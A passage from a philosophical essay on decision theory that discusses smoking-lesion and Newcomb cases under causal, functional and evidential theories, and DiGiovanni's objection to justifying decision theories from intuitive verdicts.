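Nothing in Susan's case corresponds to the simulation, so a follower of CDT can smoke and still take one box when the predictor simulates people. Gibbard and Harper claim that nobody can consistently do both. For followers of CDT, that claim holds if the predictor uses statistics, but it can fail if the predictor simulates the person choosing.

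### Can verdicts about cases settle the matter?

Much of this debate starts from a verdict about a case and looks for a theory that gives that verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favour that it recommends smoking and taking one box, and Neal hopes that readers who would smoke will come to accept taking both boxes. DiGiovanni (2026) objects to this use of verdicts in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. Someone who feels strongly that they should play a dice game, and then picks whatever odds would justify playing, is reasoning backwards. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists do something similar when they use the act that seems right to justify a claim about how to decide. Balancing such verdicts against general principles doesn't remove the problem.

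On this view, a strong feeling that Susan should smoke is useful mainly because it leads us to look for the reason behind it. The reason might be that an act is worth choosing only for what it causes, which also supports taking both boxes when the predictor uses statistics. It might be that Susan has already learned from her desire everything she could learn from smoking, which doesn't settle how many boxes to take. Or it might be that cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function, which supports smoking but would support taking one box when the predictor has an accurate model of you. FDT's supporters would then need a reason to think of an agent as a function other than that doing so gives the answers they want.

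DiGiovanni may underrate verdicts, since people can often recognise a bad decision before they can explain what is wrong with it. But even if the verdict on Susan is correct, it is a poor test of these theories, because causalists, supporters of FDT and evidentialists like Ahmed all accept it.
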